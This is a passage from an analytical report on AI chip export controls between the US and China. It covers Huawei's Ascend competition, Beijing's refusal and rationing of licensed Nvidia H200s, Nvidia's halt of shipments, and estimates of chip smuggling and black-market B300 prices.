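Many critics think the controls have defeated their own purpose. While Nvidia held 90% of the market, Chinese AI companies had little reason to put up with Huawei's weaker chips and software. The controls sent them to Huawei, which overtook Nvidia in 2025 as China's main source of new computing power, by Epoch AI's count. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* observes that Chinese chip production has sped up as American controls have tightened.

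Hugging Face calls this a correlation, and China had other reasons to build up its chip industry. Its 2017 national AI plan named hardware as a weakness five years before the chip controls, and large subsidies followed. Some of Huawei's growth would therefore have happened without the controls.

The dispute is largely about whether Huawei lacks customers or production capacity. Its factories are full and its buyers are waiting, so the extra orders it gets when Nvidia is kept out can't raise output much until China has more memory and better chipmaking machines, both of which the controls restrict. Huawei also shipped half a million chips in 2024, when Chinese companies were buying roughly a million from Nvidia. Even if the controls were responsible for every Ascend chip made in 2026, those 880,000 H100-equivalents would replace less than a third of the three million H200s in the Council on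 Foreign Relations' example.

The critics have a better argument about software. Nvidia's software is good partly because leading AI companies have spent years finding its faults. Now that DeepSeek and others have to use Ascend chips, they find faults in Huawei's software too, and Huawei can fix them and use what it learns to design its next chips. Epoch AI thinks this could improve Huawei's chips faster than their specifications suggest, though it puts the software years behind Nvidia's. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, already call Huawei's software "mature and well developed". If they are right, the controls may have driven some Chinese customers away from Nvidia for good, while still leaving China with fewer chips through the 2020s.

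### Would Chinese companies have wanted more chips?

Chatham House's objection that better algorithms can make up for weaker hardware applies especially to China. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, TIME reports, a small gap for companies with so much less computing power. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could grow to nine months. Scarcity probably pushed Chinese engineers to use their chips better, but DeepSeek, despite its efficiency, is still waiting for chips. American companies can also adopt the methods that Chinese companies publish, and a company that needs half as many chips for each answer can serve twice as many users with the same number.

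Even without controls, Chinese companies might also have bought fewer chips than American ones. China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. This is a good reason to doubt that China would have matched American growth. But the chip shortage probably explains some of the low revenue, since a company can't sell computing power it doesn't have. The largest buyers can also pay for chips with money from their other businesses. Alibaba's capital spending rose 60% in a year to $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If a third of that went on H100s at $25,000 each, it would pay for 100,000 of them in three months, more than the whole of Horinger.

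### Running DeepSeek on Huawei's chips

On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950. The system already handled substantial customer traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Over two hours, it typically began to answer within 277 milliseconds and then wrote about 138 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second for each user. These are good speeds for a commercial service, even though DeepSeek chose the two hours and the system could reuse earlier calculations for most of the text it received.

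The 950DT's value for money is less clear. CFi.CN's *国模国芯加速协同 昇腾950DT承接DeepSeek大模型推理* (2026) reports that each 950DT brought in about 118 yuan an hour, against 318 on an unnamed comparison system, and presents this as an advantage for Huawei. That is an advantage only if the 950DT costs less than 37% as much to buy and run. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000, half that of Nvidia's B300. If the B300 was the comparison, DeepSeek got less for its money from Huawei, though this matters little to a company that can't legally buy a B300.

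Training is harder to move to Huawei's chips. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but went back to Nvidia without completing a run. But Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, has since reported training a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's system by 2027 or 2028.

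Huawei's chips can therefore replace Nvidia's for much of the work of serving users, and increasingly for training, but they are scarce. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) describes a reported plan by DeepSeek to install 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia. That is half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Together they would have the computing power of about 80,000 H100s, roughly the same as Horinger.

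### What limited the most advanced chips

Since October 2022, the US government has not licensed exports of Nvidia's leading chips to China, first the H100 and later the B200 and its successors. China therefore received none of them legally, but the export controls made a difference only if it would otherwise have received some.

China would almost certainly have imported H100s if US rules had allowed it. Chinese companies bought 1.5 million of the slower H20s up to April 2025, and Beijing allowed those imports. The companies had the money and electricity to install that many chips, and they wanted faster ones enough to smuggle them and to rent them abroad. The main limit was therefore US eligibility rules. Without them, the worldwide shortage would still have limited how many H100s China got, but the number would have been well above zero.

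It is harder to tell how far US controls are what keeps the B200 out of China. DeepSeek's new code also runs on Blackwell chips such as the B200, so Chinese companies would very probably buy the chip if they could. But by late 2026 Beijing was holding back H200s that Washington had approved for sale, and nobody has tested whether it would admit a better chip.

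## Why did China turn away chips the United States had licensed?

Until April 2025, Chinese companies were buying about 88,000 of Nvidia's H20 chips a month, and Beijing allowed the imports. That autumn they bought almost none, although the US government had resumed licensing the chip. In January 2026 Washington also began considering licences for the H200, which is nearly seven times as fast as the H20, but Chinese customs officers stopped it within days. If US eligibility rules had been the only limit on China's purchases of these two chips, sales should have jumped both times.

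### How the H20 lost its market

The US government began requiring a licence for H20 exports to China in mid-April 2025 and issued none until July. Nvidia had designed the chip for China and had few other customers for it. The company wrote off $4.5 billion of H20 stock and purchase commitments, according to The Decoder. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said Nvidia could not slow its Hopper generation of chips, which includes the H100 and H200, any further to satisfy the rules. During those three months, US export controls clearly decided whether China could get the H20.

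A few Chinese customers received licences in July. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia had no H20 revenue from China in the quarter that ended that month, but the licences had come too late for the lack of revenue to be significant. In August the Trump administration announced that it would take 15% of the proceeds, but it published no regulation requiring this. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors that H20 sales could reach $2 billion to $5 billion in the next quarter if political tensions eased, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

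Nvidia's H20 sales to China came to about $50 million that quarter. VectorShift reports in its summary of Nvidia's November 2025 investor call that the large orders never arrived. If an H20 cost about $12,500, half the price of an H100, Nvidia sold China some 4,000 in three months, compared with about 264,000 in an average quarter before the ban. The loss had little effect on Nvidia's total revenue, which *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) put at $57 billion for the quarter.

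Daily Sabah's *AI bellwether Nvidia still rides strong but shares retreat* reported that by August, Beijing had raised security concerns about Nvidia's chips and was urging Chinese businesses to use local suppliers. At the end of July, China's internet regulator had called Nvidia in to answer allegations that the H20 contained a "back door", a hidden way to track a chip or switch it off. Nvidia denied the allegations.

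Chinese authorities discouraged purchases without publishing a ban, so it is hard to say how much of the fall they caused. Nvidia blamed politics but also tougher competition in China, where Huawei's output was growing quickly. The unsettled 15% charge may have delayed some deliveries, and some buyers may have been waiting for a better chip, since President Trump had just called the H20 "obsolete". Competition alone probably can't explain a fall of more than 98%, because companies short of computing power could have bought from both Nvidia and Huawei. The H20 evidence still leaves some room to doubt the importer-side explanation, though the H200 evidence leaves much less.

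### Stopped at the border

The American policy of reviewing H200 licences case by case took effect on 15 January 2026. The same week, Chinese customs authorities told the firms that clear goods through the border that the chip was not permitted to enter. NDTV's *China Blocks Nvidia H200 AI Chip Imports Despite US Export Clearance*, citing the Financial Times and Reuters, also reports that officials warned technology companies not to buy H200s unless absolutely necessary. The officials didn't say whether this was a formal ban or a temporary measure. Nvidia had expected more than a million orders from China, and its suppliers had been working at full capacity to begin shipping in March. Some suppliers then paused production.

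The customs order did not show much by itself, because a company needs an American licence as well as Chinese permission, and Washington took time to issue licences. By May it had approved about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and the online retailer JD.com. The Financial Times reported that each could buy up to 100,000 H200s. If all ten had received the maximum allowance, they could have bought a million chips, about as many as Nvidia had expected to sell.

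On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS as Under Secretary of Commerce, told a House committee that there had been "very few shipments" under the licences and called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin (2026), *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Kessler had an interest in reassuring lawmakers who disliked the sales, but his agency issues the licences and is well placed to know what exporters have shipped under them. Nvidia's figures also support his account. In the quarter to 26 July, H200 products for customers based in China made up less than 1% of its $89 billion data centre revenue, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026).

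The US government had therefore licensed far more chips than Nvidia was delivering, and Nvidia had plenty to deliver.

### Ten thousand chips each

Beijing loosened its restrictions slightly that July. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports that the Chinese government planned to let selected companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, buy limited numbers of H200s. Each would have to explain why a Chinese chip wouldn't do. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report, cites an earlier article in the technology publication The Information, which said the approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. Officials meant the chips for training models and wanted companies to run finished models for customers on Chinese processors.

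The first sizeable deliveries followed in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips. Tom's Hardware reports that every purchase needed separate approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. Lenovo, which builds servers around the chips, told Chinese customers they could order again, but they still needed the commission's permission to buy.

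The government also told companies to keep most of their US-licensed chips outside the mainland. The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia was "stuck" with half a million chips*, drawing on the Financial Times, reports that they could install the chips in Hong Kong, which is outside the mainland's customs border and covered by the American licences. But Hong Kong has few suitable data centres and too little spare electricity to run many more soon.

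If ten companies each put 10,000 H200s on the mainland and 90,000 in Hong Kong, the 900,000 chips in Hong Kong, at up to 700 watts each, would need around 1,300 megawatts with cooling and other equipment, more than a typical nuclear reactor produces. Beijing had accepted a large number of chips but directed most of them to Hong Kong, which couldn't power them. The power shortage mattered only because the government had kept those chips off the mainland, where provinces such as Inner Mongolia had electricity to spare. A researcher who read only the permissions would miss this, recording an acceptance of up to 100,000 chips per company and blaming the shortfall on a lack of absorptive capacity.

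In early November Reuters reported that several major Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each. Beijing had still not approved large-scale imports, and about 600,000 of the chips were sitting in Hong Kong. Installing them on the mainland would have added about a third to the AI computing power that ChinaTalk counted inside China.

### Do the sales figures fit the stockpile?

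Nvidia's sales to China were much smaller than that stockpile. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) quotes Kress as saying Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter to 25 October 2026. The table converts the reported sales into numbers of chips, using a price of $12,500 for an H20 and an assumed price of $27,000 for an H200.

| Quarter ending | Licensed chip | Nvidia's sales to China | Approximate number of chips |
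|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | H20 | None | 0 |
| October 2025 | H20 | $50 million | 4,000 |
| July 2026 | H200 | Under $890 million | Under 33,000 |
| October 2026 | H200 | $2.4 billion | 90,000 |

Nvidia had therefore sold China at most about 120,000 H200s by late October, and fewer if the revenue included other server parts. Yet 600,000 chips at the same price would have brought in $16 billion. Sales after 25 October can't account for the difference, because Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter included no revenue from these sales.

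Most of the chips in Hong Kong probably still belonged to Nvidia, which records a sale only when it delivers to a customer. In August the Financial Times had reported that Nvidia held about 500,000 H200s, built mainly for China. That number is plausible given the size of Nvidia's inventory. The company told investors that its Hopper shipments were less profitable than its average product, on which it kept about 75% of the price, so each H200 must have cost it more than a quarter of its $27,000 price. Half a million would have cost at least $3.4 billion, about a tenth of the $32 billion of inventory Nvidia reported in July.

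This answer also has a problem. Nvidia would have had to pay a 25% tariff, or roughly $3.4 billion, to take half a million unsold chips through the required testing in the United States. It might have done so if it expected Beijing to relent, but the risk would have been large. Nvidia may instead have sold some of the chips to server makers and not counted those as sales to China. The 600,000 figure could also be too high, since Reuters attributed it to two unnamed people and Nvidia did not comment.

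The conclusion that Beijing refused the chips doesn't depend on the size of the stockpile. If five companies had each brought 10,000 H200s into mainland China by November, the total would be 50,000 chips. That is 5% of the million that American licences may have allowed, well under half of the most that Nvidia could have sold, and a quarter of the 200,000 that Beijing was reportedly prepared to approve.

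### Nvidia stops shipping

On 17 November Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She didn't give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent.

Huang, who had negotiated the H200 arrangement with Trump, resigned the week before Nvidia halted H200 sales to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) links his departure partly to his relationship with the head of a company under investigation for smuggling Nvidia chips into China. On the day of the halt, Nvidia announced a board committee to oversee export controls and national security policy. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace".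 Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) describes the new management as clearly more cautious about China than Huang had been.

The US government had also issued its rule on overseas data centres the day before. That rule covers chips outside China, so it did not require Nvidia to stop selling H200s to licensed Chinese buyers. The board may still have taken it as a sign that opinion in Washington had turned against those sales, especially as a hostile Congress was preparing to write chip restrictions into law.

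Nvidia could give up the sales without much commercial harm. The $2.4 billion was 2.2% of the $107.6 billion in data centre revenue that it reported for the quarter, and the chips earned less than its average margin. Nvidia expects to be short of supply until at least early 2028, so it can probably find other buyers for its H200s.

The halt may not be final. In August, Nvidia left China out of its quarterly forecast, citing political uncertainty, but then sold $2.4 billion there that quarter. The November statement that shipments had stopped was new, however.

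While the halt lasts, Nvidia is the binding constraint on H200 imports. Even if Beijing opened the border tomorrow, Nvidia would ship no new licensed chips, whatever happened to those in Hong Kong. Neither government ordered the halt, but both may have contributed to it, Washington by making the sales politically risky and Beijing by keeping them too small to be worth the risk.

### What Chinese companies wanted

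Chinese companies such as ByteDance still wanted H200s, so Beijing's refusal blocked purchases they would otherwise have made. The companies applied for American permission to buy the chips, took the 10,000 each that Beijing allowed, and paid well above normal prices on the unofficial market. Some reportedly held American licences for ten times as many, so US approval was not what held up their purchases.

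BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), another Reuters report, says that the three companies ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500s. These graphics cards, made for workstations and business servers, are slow enough for Nvidia to sell in China under the export rules. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Tech Firms ByteDance, Alibaba & Tencent Order Over ₹3.3 Lakh Crore* says the buyers were looking for the most powerful Nvidia product they could legally obtain. American law would have let them buy the much faster H200, so the Chinese government's restrictions help explain why they ordered a graphics card instead.

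*传字节、阿里、腾讯订购超300万张英伟达GPU，总价逾350亿美元* (杨, 2026) puts orders from all Chinese customers at more than six million cards, at a list price of about $11,400 each. Nvidia expected to make no more than three million of them worldwide in 2027. It told partners it might supply only 5% to 10% of what customers had ordered, and Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, reports that the company blamed American restrictions it called outdated. By early November, Chinese buyers expected to receive only tens of thousands of cards by early 2027, about 1% of their orders, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia: China expected to receive only 1% of 6 million RTX chips* (2026).

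These numbers almost certainly overstate what the companies need. A buyer that expects to get a tenth of its order has good reason to order ten times as many cards as it wants. The three companies' orders also add up to more than Alibaba's capital spending for a year, at the rate it reported for the third quarter of 2026. But even a tenth of six million cards would cost nearly $7 billion, and companies willing to pay this much for Nvidia's slower products had not lost interest in its faster ones.

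The orders also make it more likely that official discouragement caused most of the collapse in H20 sales in 2025. Nvidia had partly blamed competition, which would mean that Chinese companies no longer wanted slowed-down American chips, but a year later they were competing to buy them. This doesn't prove that they wanted H20s in autumn 2025, because demand for AI had grown in the meantime.

By late 2026 a Chinese company trying to buy three different Nvidia chips would have run into three different obstacles.

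| Chip | American rules | Chinese government | Nvidia's supply | Binding constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | BIS refuses by default | Nobody has tested it | Short | American eligibility |
| H200, until 17 November | About ten licensed companies, with up to 100,000 chips each | About 10,000 each on the mainland for several companies | Hundreds of thousands ready | Chinese acceptance |
| H200, after 17 November | Licensing policy unchanged | Large imports still not approved | Nvidia has stopped shipping | The seller |
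| RTX Pro 5500 | Within the export rules | No reported refusal | Perhaps 5% to 10% of orders | The seller |

The buyers were mostly the same few companies, with the same money and power supplies. Neither U.S. export controls nor China's acceptance explains China's access to AI chips as a whole, because the deciding factor varies by chip model and, for the H200, changed in a single day.

### Why Beijing said no

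The Chinese government hasn't explained its decisions in detail, and two of the agencies involved did not answer Reuters' questions. Observers have suggested several motives, and each would lead Beijing to make different exceptions, so the chips it did admit are evidence about its motives.

Those exceptions are roughly what one would expect if the government mainly wanted to keep Chinese customers for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. An economic planning agency decides each case, and a company has to show that domestic chips can't meet its needs. Officials favour imports for training, where most Chinese AI companies still rely on Nvidia, and reserve running finished models for Chinese processors, which can already do much of that work.

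Turning away H200s didn't help Huawei sell more Ascend chips in 2026, because it already had more customers than it could supply. Any benefit must come later. A chipmaker that invests in a new factory needs to know that it will still have customers when the factory opens, and a million H200s would have given Chinese companies reason to keep writing their software for Nvidia's chips for several more years. The analysts Feng quotes describe the July easing similarly, as a way to relieve the shortage of training chips while domestic makers develop better ones.

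Reuters attributes the refusal to concern about depending on American technology, and the H20 ban of April 2025 had given Beijing recent grounds for it. But H200s keep working after an embargo begins, so a government that feared only the next embargo should have stockpiled them while it could, as Chinese companies did with high-bandwidth memory in late 2024. The fear makes more sense if it concerns future generations of chips. If a country's developers all use Nvidia's software, they will want Nvidia's next chip too, and Washington may refuse to license it. Reducing that dependence means keeping Huawei in business, which is also what a protectionist government would do, so it is hard to tell from the evidence which motive Beijing had.

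Fear of hidden functions would better explain a ban on Nvidia chips in government or military data centres than a limit on how many an internet company may buy. If Beijing believed that Washington could spy through H200s or switch them off, it probably wouldn't have let ByteDance and Tencent bring in 20,000 of them to train models. The suspicion isn't absurd, though, because a Chinese official could easily imagine that the tracking mechanism proposed in the Chip Security Act might do more than track.

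Beijing may also have disliked the American conditions, particularly the tariff and the requirement to disclose remote customers. But it discouraged purchases of the H20 before those conditions existed, and since July it has admitted some H200s under them.

The remaining possibility is that China refused the chips as a negotiating tactic. In January 2026 it wasn't clear whether Beijing was doing that or protecting its chipmakers. The H200 offer had come out of talks between Trump and Xi Jinping, and China might have declined it in the hope of getting something better, such as Blackwell chips. But a threat to refuse goods works best when the seller badly needs the sale, and Nvidia had more demand elsewhere than it could meet. The unsold stock must have been a nuisance, and the US Treasury lost some tariff revenue, but neither was likely to make Washington concede much. The July easing also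 came without any obvious American concession. It reportedly happened because Chinese developers didn't have enough computing power for training.

Beijing therefore seems most likely to be trying to preserve a future market for Chinese chips while importing just enough Nvidia hardware to keep its leading companies competitive. According to the Financial Times, worry that the restrictions were holding back local developers prompted the August approvals. A country's willingness to accept foreign chips can also change. China went from a customs ban to rationed imports within seven months, as the drawbacks of refusing the chips became clearer.

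China's treatment of the RTX Pro 5500 could test this account. Workstation cards generally lack the fast links that join thousands of chips for a large training run, so companies would use them mostly to run finished models, which is the business Beijing wants to reserve for Chinese processors. If Beijing admits hundreds of thousands of the cards, protecting Chinese chipmakers can't be as important a motive as it seems. If it stops them at the border once Nvidia has enough to ship, the evidence for that motive becomes much stronger.

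### Would Beijing have refused without export controls?

A defender of the exporter-side explanation can accept all this and still object that China refused the second-best chip only because it couldn't have the best one. The objection makes some economic sense. Without Blackwell chips, a million H200s would not have let Chinese companies catch up with their American competitors, but would still have taken customers away from Huawei. If the best chips had been available, refusing them would have harmed China far more. On this view, the customs ban of January 2026 was a delayed effect of the American controls that began in October 2022.

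Exclusion from the best chips was not enough to make Beijing refuse weaker ones. China had been cut off for two and a half years before it turned against them, and during that time it let companies buy the A800, the H800 and then the H20. It later refused a chip far better than those it had admitted in huge numbers.

By the summer of 2025, Huawei was making hundreds of thousands of AI chips a year, which gave Beijing a domestic chipmaker to protect and an alternative to offer buyers who wanted Nvidia's chips. The April ban had also shown that Washington might stop sales of even a chip that Nvidia had deliberately weakened. Chinese industrial policy and American controls both contributed to Huawei's growth, while the April ban was solely Washington's decision.

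A weaker form of the objection still holds, because American controls very probably made China less willing to accept American chips. Without them, China might have refused far fewer chips, or refused them later. Nobody can say how much later, because China's plans for self-sufficiency are older than the controls. A government probably needs a domestic chipmaker of some size before it can refuse chips in this way, and hardly any other importing country has one.

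But the objection concerns how Beijing came to refuse the chips, and a refusal limits imports whatever its origin. In August 2026, the United States had licensed far more H200s than China would admit, and Nvidia held hundreds of thousands of finished chips. Approval from the planning commission would have let more chips into the mainland, whereas further American licences would not have.

If the United States licensed the B200, it would become clear whether Beijing's reluctance extends to the best chips. Beijing's treatment of the H200 suggests that it would admit some B200s. It makes exceptions for work that Chinese chips can't yet do well, and the B200's lead over those chips is much larger than the H200's. It would probably ration B200s too. The AI Overwatch Act would block such a license for at least 18 months.

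## What do smuggling and overseas rental show about each government's control?

Until 2026, Chinese companies had almost no chance of a US licence to import an H100 or a B200, but many used both. Some bought smuggled chips, and others rented chips that stayed in Malaysia, Indonesia or elsewhere. The size of this trade indicates how far US rules kept Chinese companies from using these chips, and its prices help to show when Beijing's restrictions also mattered.

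### How many chips did smugglers bring in?

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, which would be about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. The 90% interval is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because nobody can count the chips directly. Epoch AI therefore estimated the total twice, once from evidence of diversion from the legal supply chain and once from evidence of resale in China. Nearly every smuggled chip goes through both steps, so the two results should roughly agree.

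The diversion estimate starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that about 157,000 chips, with the computing power of 282,000 H100s, went missing or were sent to China in 2024 and 2025. Two cases account for nearly 90% of that computing power. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of selling $2.5 billion of Nvidia-based servers to a front company that sent many of them on to China. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia found about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may be in China, but the shortfall alone doesn't prove that they are.

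Epoch AI reduces the alleged total to allow for false reports and chips that never arrived, then raises it to allow for undetected smuggling. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China, the true total would be about 190,000 if investigators detect 80% of smuggling, 600,000 if they detect 25%, and 1.5 million if they detect 10%. Epoch AI's diversion estimate is close to the figures in this example, with a median of 530,000 and a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million, because it uses about the same detection rates. (It gives the upper limit as 80% in one place and 60% in another, which affects only the low end of the estimate.) The central rate of 25% comes partly from studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch AI expects investigators to detect chip smuggling more often than drug smuggling, since catching one repeat offender can reveal years of earlier shipments. This is reasonable,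 but the detection rate is still a guess, and lowering it from 80% to 10% raises the estimate eightfold.

Epoch AI calculates its resale estimate by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles. Reporters found 70 to 100 sellers in 2024, some with a few dozen chips a month and others with orders for thousands. Epoch AI assumes a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips per seller per year, then adds about a fifth for buyers who bypass these sellers. The median estimate is 700,000, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

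To combine the methods, Epoch AI draws thousands of random values from each and averages them, giving more weight to the diversion method. The combined median is still closer to the resale figure because both sets include a few very large values. Draws of 400,000 from one method and 1.6 million from the other, for example, average one million, well above either median. Averaging also narrows the range, which is fully justified only if the two methods' errors are unrelated. Some cases appear in both, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than Epoch AI's interval.

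ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from about 194,000 to 1.3 million. This only modestly supports Epoch AI's figure, since both drew on the same 2024 study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro case became public, and another case of that size could change every estimate again.

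### Evidence in official records

Customs statistics provide a separate check. Juniewicz found a mismatch between Chinese and Malaysian records of the server trade that leaves $3.2 billion unexplained for 2024–25. The servers in the Supermicro case cost about $18,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, just over a quarter of Epoch AI's median. Many of those chips may already be counted in the median, so the two figures can't be added.

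Smuggling is the most likely explanation for much of the mismatch, because the gap is large, runs in the direction smuggling would produce, and appears on a route where investigators have found other cases. The mismatch could also have innocent causes, since some of the servers may contain no AI chips and customs records often disagree about goods that pass through a third place.

In *Covert Compute*, a study for the US research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) looked for individual purchases and shipments. She found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. She also found 50 shipments, worth a total of $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. These sums are far smaller than Epoch AI's because Kondi counted only chips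 named in the documents. She says the sums almost certainly understate the trade.

The university contracts are more useful as evidence of who was buying. They come from cities across China, including Beijing, Xiamen and Kunming. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) reports that one buyer, a state institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, purchased four A100s for a communications platform. Costello's *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (2026) examined more than 3,800 military and government purchasing records and found 374 companies involved in supplying such chips.

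Some of these chips may have entered China legally, before US rules covered them, so a university that bought a used A100 in 2025 might have broken no rule. Legal entry cannot explain the presence of Blackwell chips, which the United States has never licensed for China. Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that two Chinese companies installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder.

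### How much did US controls still hold back?

Epoch AI estimates that smuggling roughly tripled in 2025, from 159,000 H100-equivalents to 480,000. The number of chips rose by only two-thirds, and the rest of the increase came from smugglers switching to more powerful models. Part of the growth came after Washington stopped H20 sales in April 2025. Smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of chips over the next three months, according to a Financial Times investigation that Epoch AI cites.

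At 480,000 H100-equivalents a year, smuggling supplied about three times as much rated computing power per month as the H20 trade had. Many chips therefore got past the controls, but open trade would probably have supplied much more. Without controls, Chinese companies might have had, for example, 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or 3 million H100-equivalents. That share is below China's actual share of known clusters in 2022. Legal imports and Chinese factories supplied about 1.4 million, which leaves a gap of 1.6 million. Smuggled chips would fill about 40% of that gap at Epoch AI's median estimate, less than a fifth at the low end of its range, and all of it at the high end.

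These totals also don't account for the lack of support for smuggled chips. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia won't service them, so it is unclear how many work well in very large clusters.

Prices give a better idea of how tight the controls were at a particular time. A server with eight B300s, which are among Nvidia's most powerful chips, costs about $550,000 in the US, according to *倒卖B300* (2026), an investigation by the Chinese business magazine 财经杂志. The table compares that with asking prices in China, converted at 7 yuan to the dollar.

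| Date | Asking price in China for a B300 server | Multiple of the US price |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 4 million yuan | About 1 |
| April 2026 | 5.5–7 million yuan | 1.4–1.8 |
| June 2026 | Over 8 million yuan | Over 2 |
| September 2026 | Over 15 million yuan | About 4 |
| 10 October 2026 | Over 17 million yuan | Over 4 |
| Early December 2026 | $3 million | 5.5 |

The December 2025 and June 2026 prices come from Financial Times interviews with dealers, summarised in TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026). The latest price comes from 方 (2026), in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, found a price of up to $3.4 million in late November.

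The United States barred the B300 from China throughout this period, but the ban added little to the price at first and multiplied it by more than five a year later. Enforcement had changed in the United States and South-East Asia. By spring 2026, American prosecutors had charged the Supermicro employees, and Epoch AI thought that the disruption of several large smuggling operations might reduce the flow of chips. Chinese demand for computing power was also growing, so enforcement doesn't explain the whole price rise.

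Asking prices may also exaggerate what buyers pay. The magazine followed a middleman who flew to Shenzhen and spent two months looking for a B300 server without completing a sale. One evening he joined 40 or 50 people outside a hotel where a supplier was supposed to be staying, and every one he asked was another middleman. According to 方, B300 servers had sold out in Shenzhen by December, so sellers asking $3 million may not have had a server to deliver.

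Enforcement depends on other governments as well as Washington. Under American pressure, Malaysia began requiring permits in 2025 to ship US-origin AI chips onward. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports that customs officers seized servers worth 52.9 million ringgit in June 2026. Associated Press' *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that they had seized another $12.2 million worth by October. Together these seizures are less than 1% of the $3.2 billion mismatch for the previous two years. The threat of inspection may have stopped more shipments than the inspections themselves. A 2025 letter from Senator Cotton's office says that Megaspeed stopped ordering from Nvidia once Malaysia and Singapore began cracking down.

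A licence doesn't guarantee control either. Chinese financing records list a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Shanghai as security for a $14 million loan, and another record lists a GB200 server made by the Taiwanese company Gigabyte at the same site. Gigabyte says it shipped the racks to Malaysia under an export licence, according to EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026). If so, the United States approved the sale but lost control of the equipment when it left Malaysia.

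### Did Beijing accept smuggled chips?

The Shanghai loan also suggests that the Chinese government tolerates restricted American chips. A borrower who feared that officials would seize a rack of them would be unlikely to register it as collateral, and few lenders would accept it. Universities and a ministry's institute named restricted chips in procurement documents, and WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* notes that Chinese companies advertise them on their websites. According to Epoch AI, reselling such chips is not illegal in China.

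This tolerance was a form of acceptance. If Beijing had wanted to keep smuggled Nvidia chips out of Chinese data centres, it could have started by acting against the sellers who advertised them and the state bodies that bought them. Customs figures also suggest acceptance. China's own import records show $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia. If many contained restricted chips, they passed openly through Chinese customs, while the countries they had left lacked a full record.

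However, resellers who are merely tolerated are less secure than those with official permission, because officials who ignore them one year can prosecute them the next. 财经杂志 warns that people in the B300 trade face legal risks in both China and the United States. Some of the tolerance may also be neglect by local officials rather than national policy.

Even so, Chinese companies installed Blackwell chips while customs officers were turning away licensed H200s. A government trying to protect Huawei could sensibly tolerate the smuggling and still block the H200s. Smuggled Blackwells were scarce and expensive, so they helped a few developers without taking many customers from Chinese chipmakers, whereas a million H200s at normal prices could have taken many more. The smuggling only partly answers whether Beijing would admit the B200 if Washington licensed it, since Beijing has tolerated Blackwell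 chips in small numbers but might not accept them in large ones.

### Why did the H200 triple in price after Washington licensed it?

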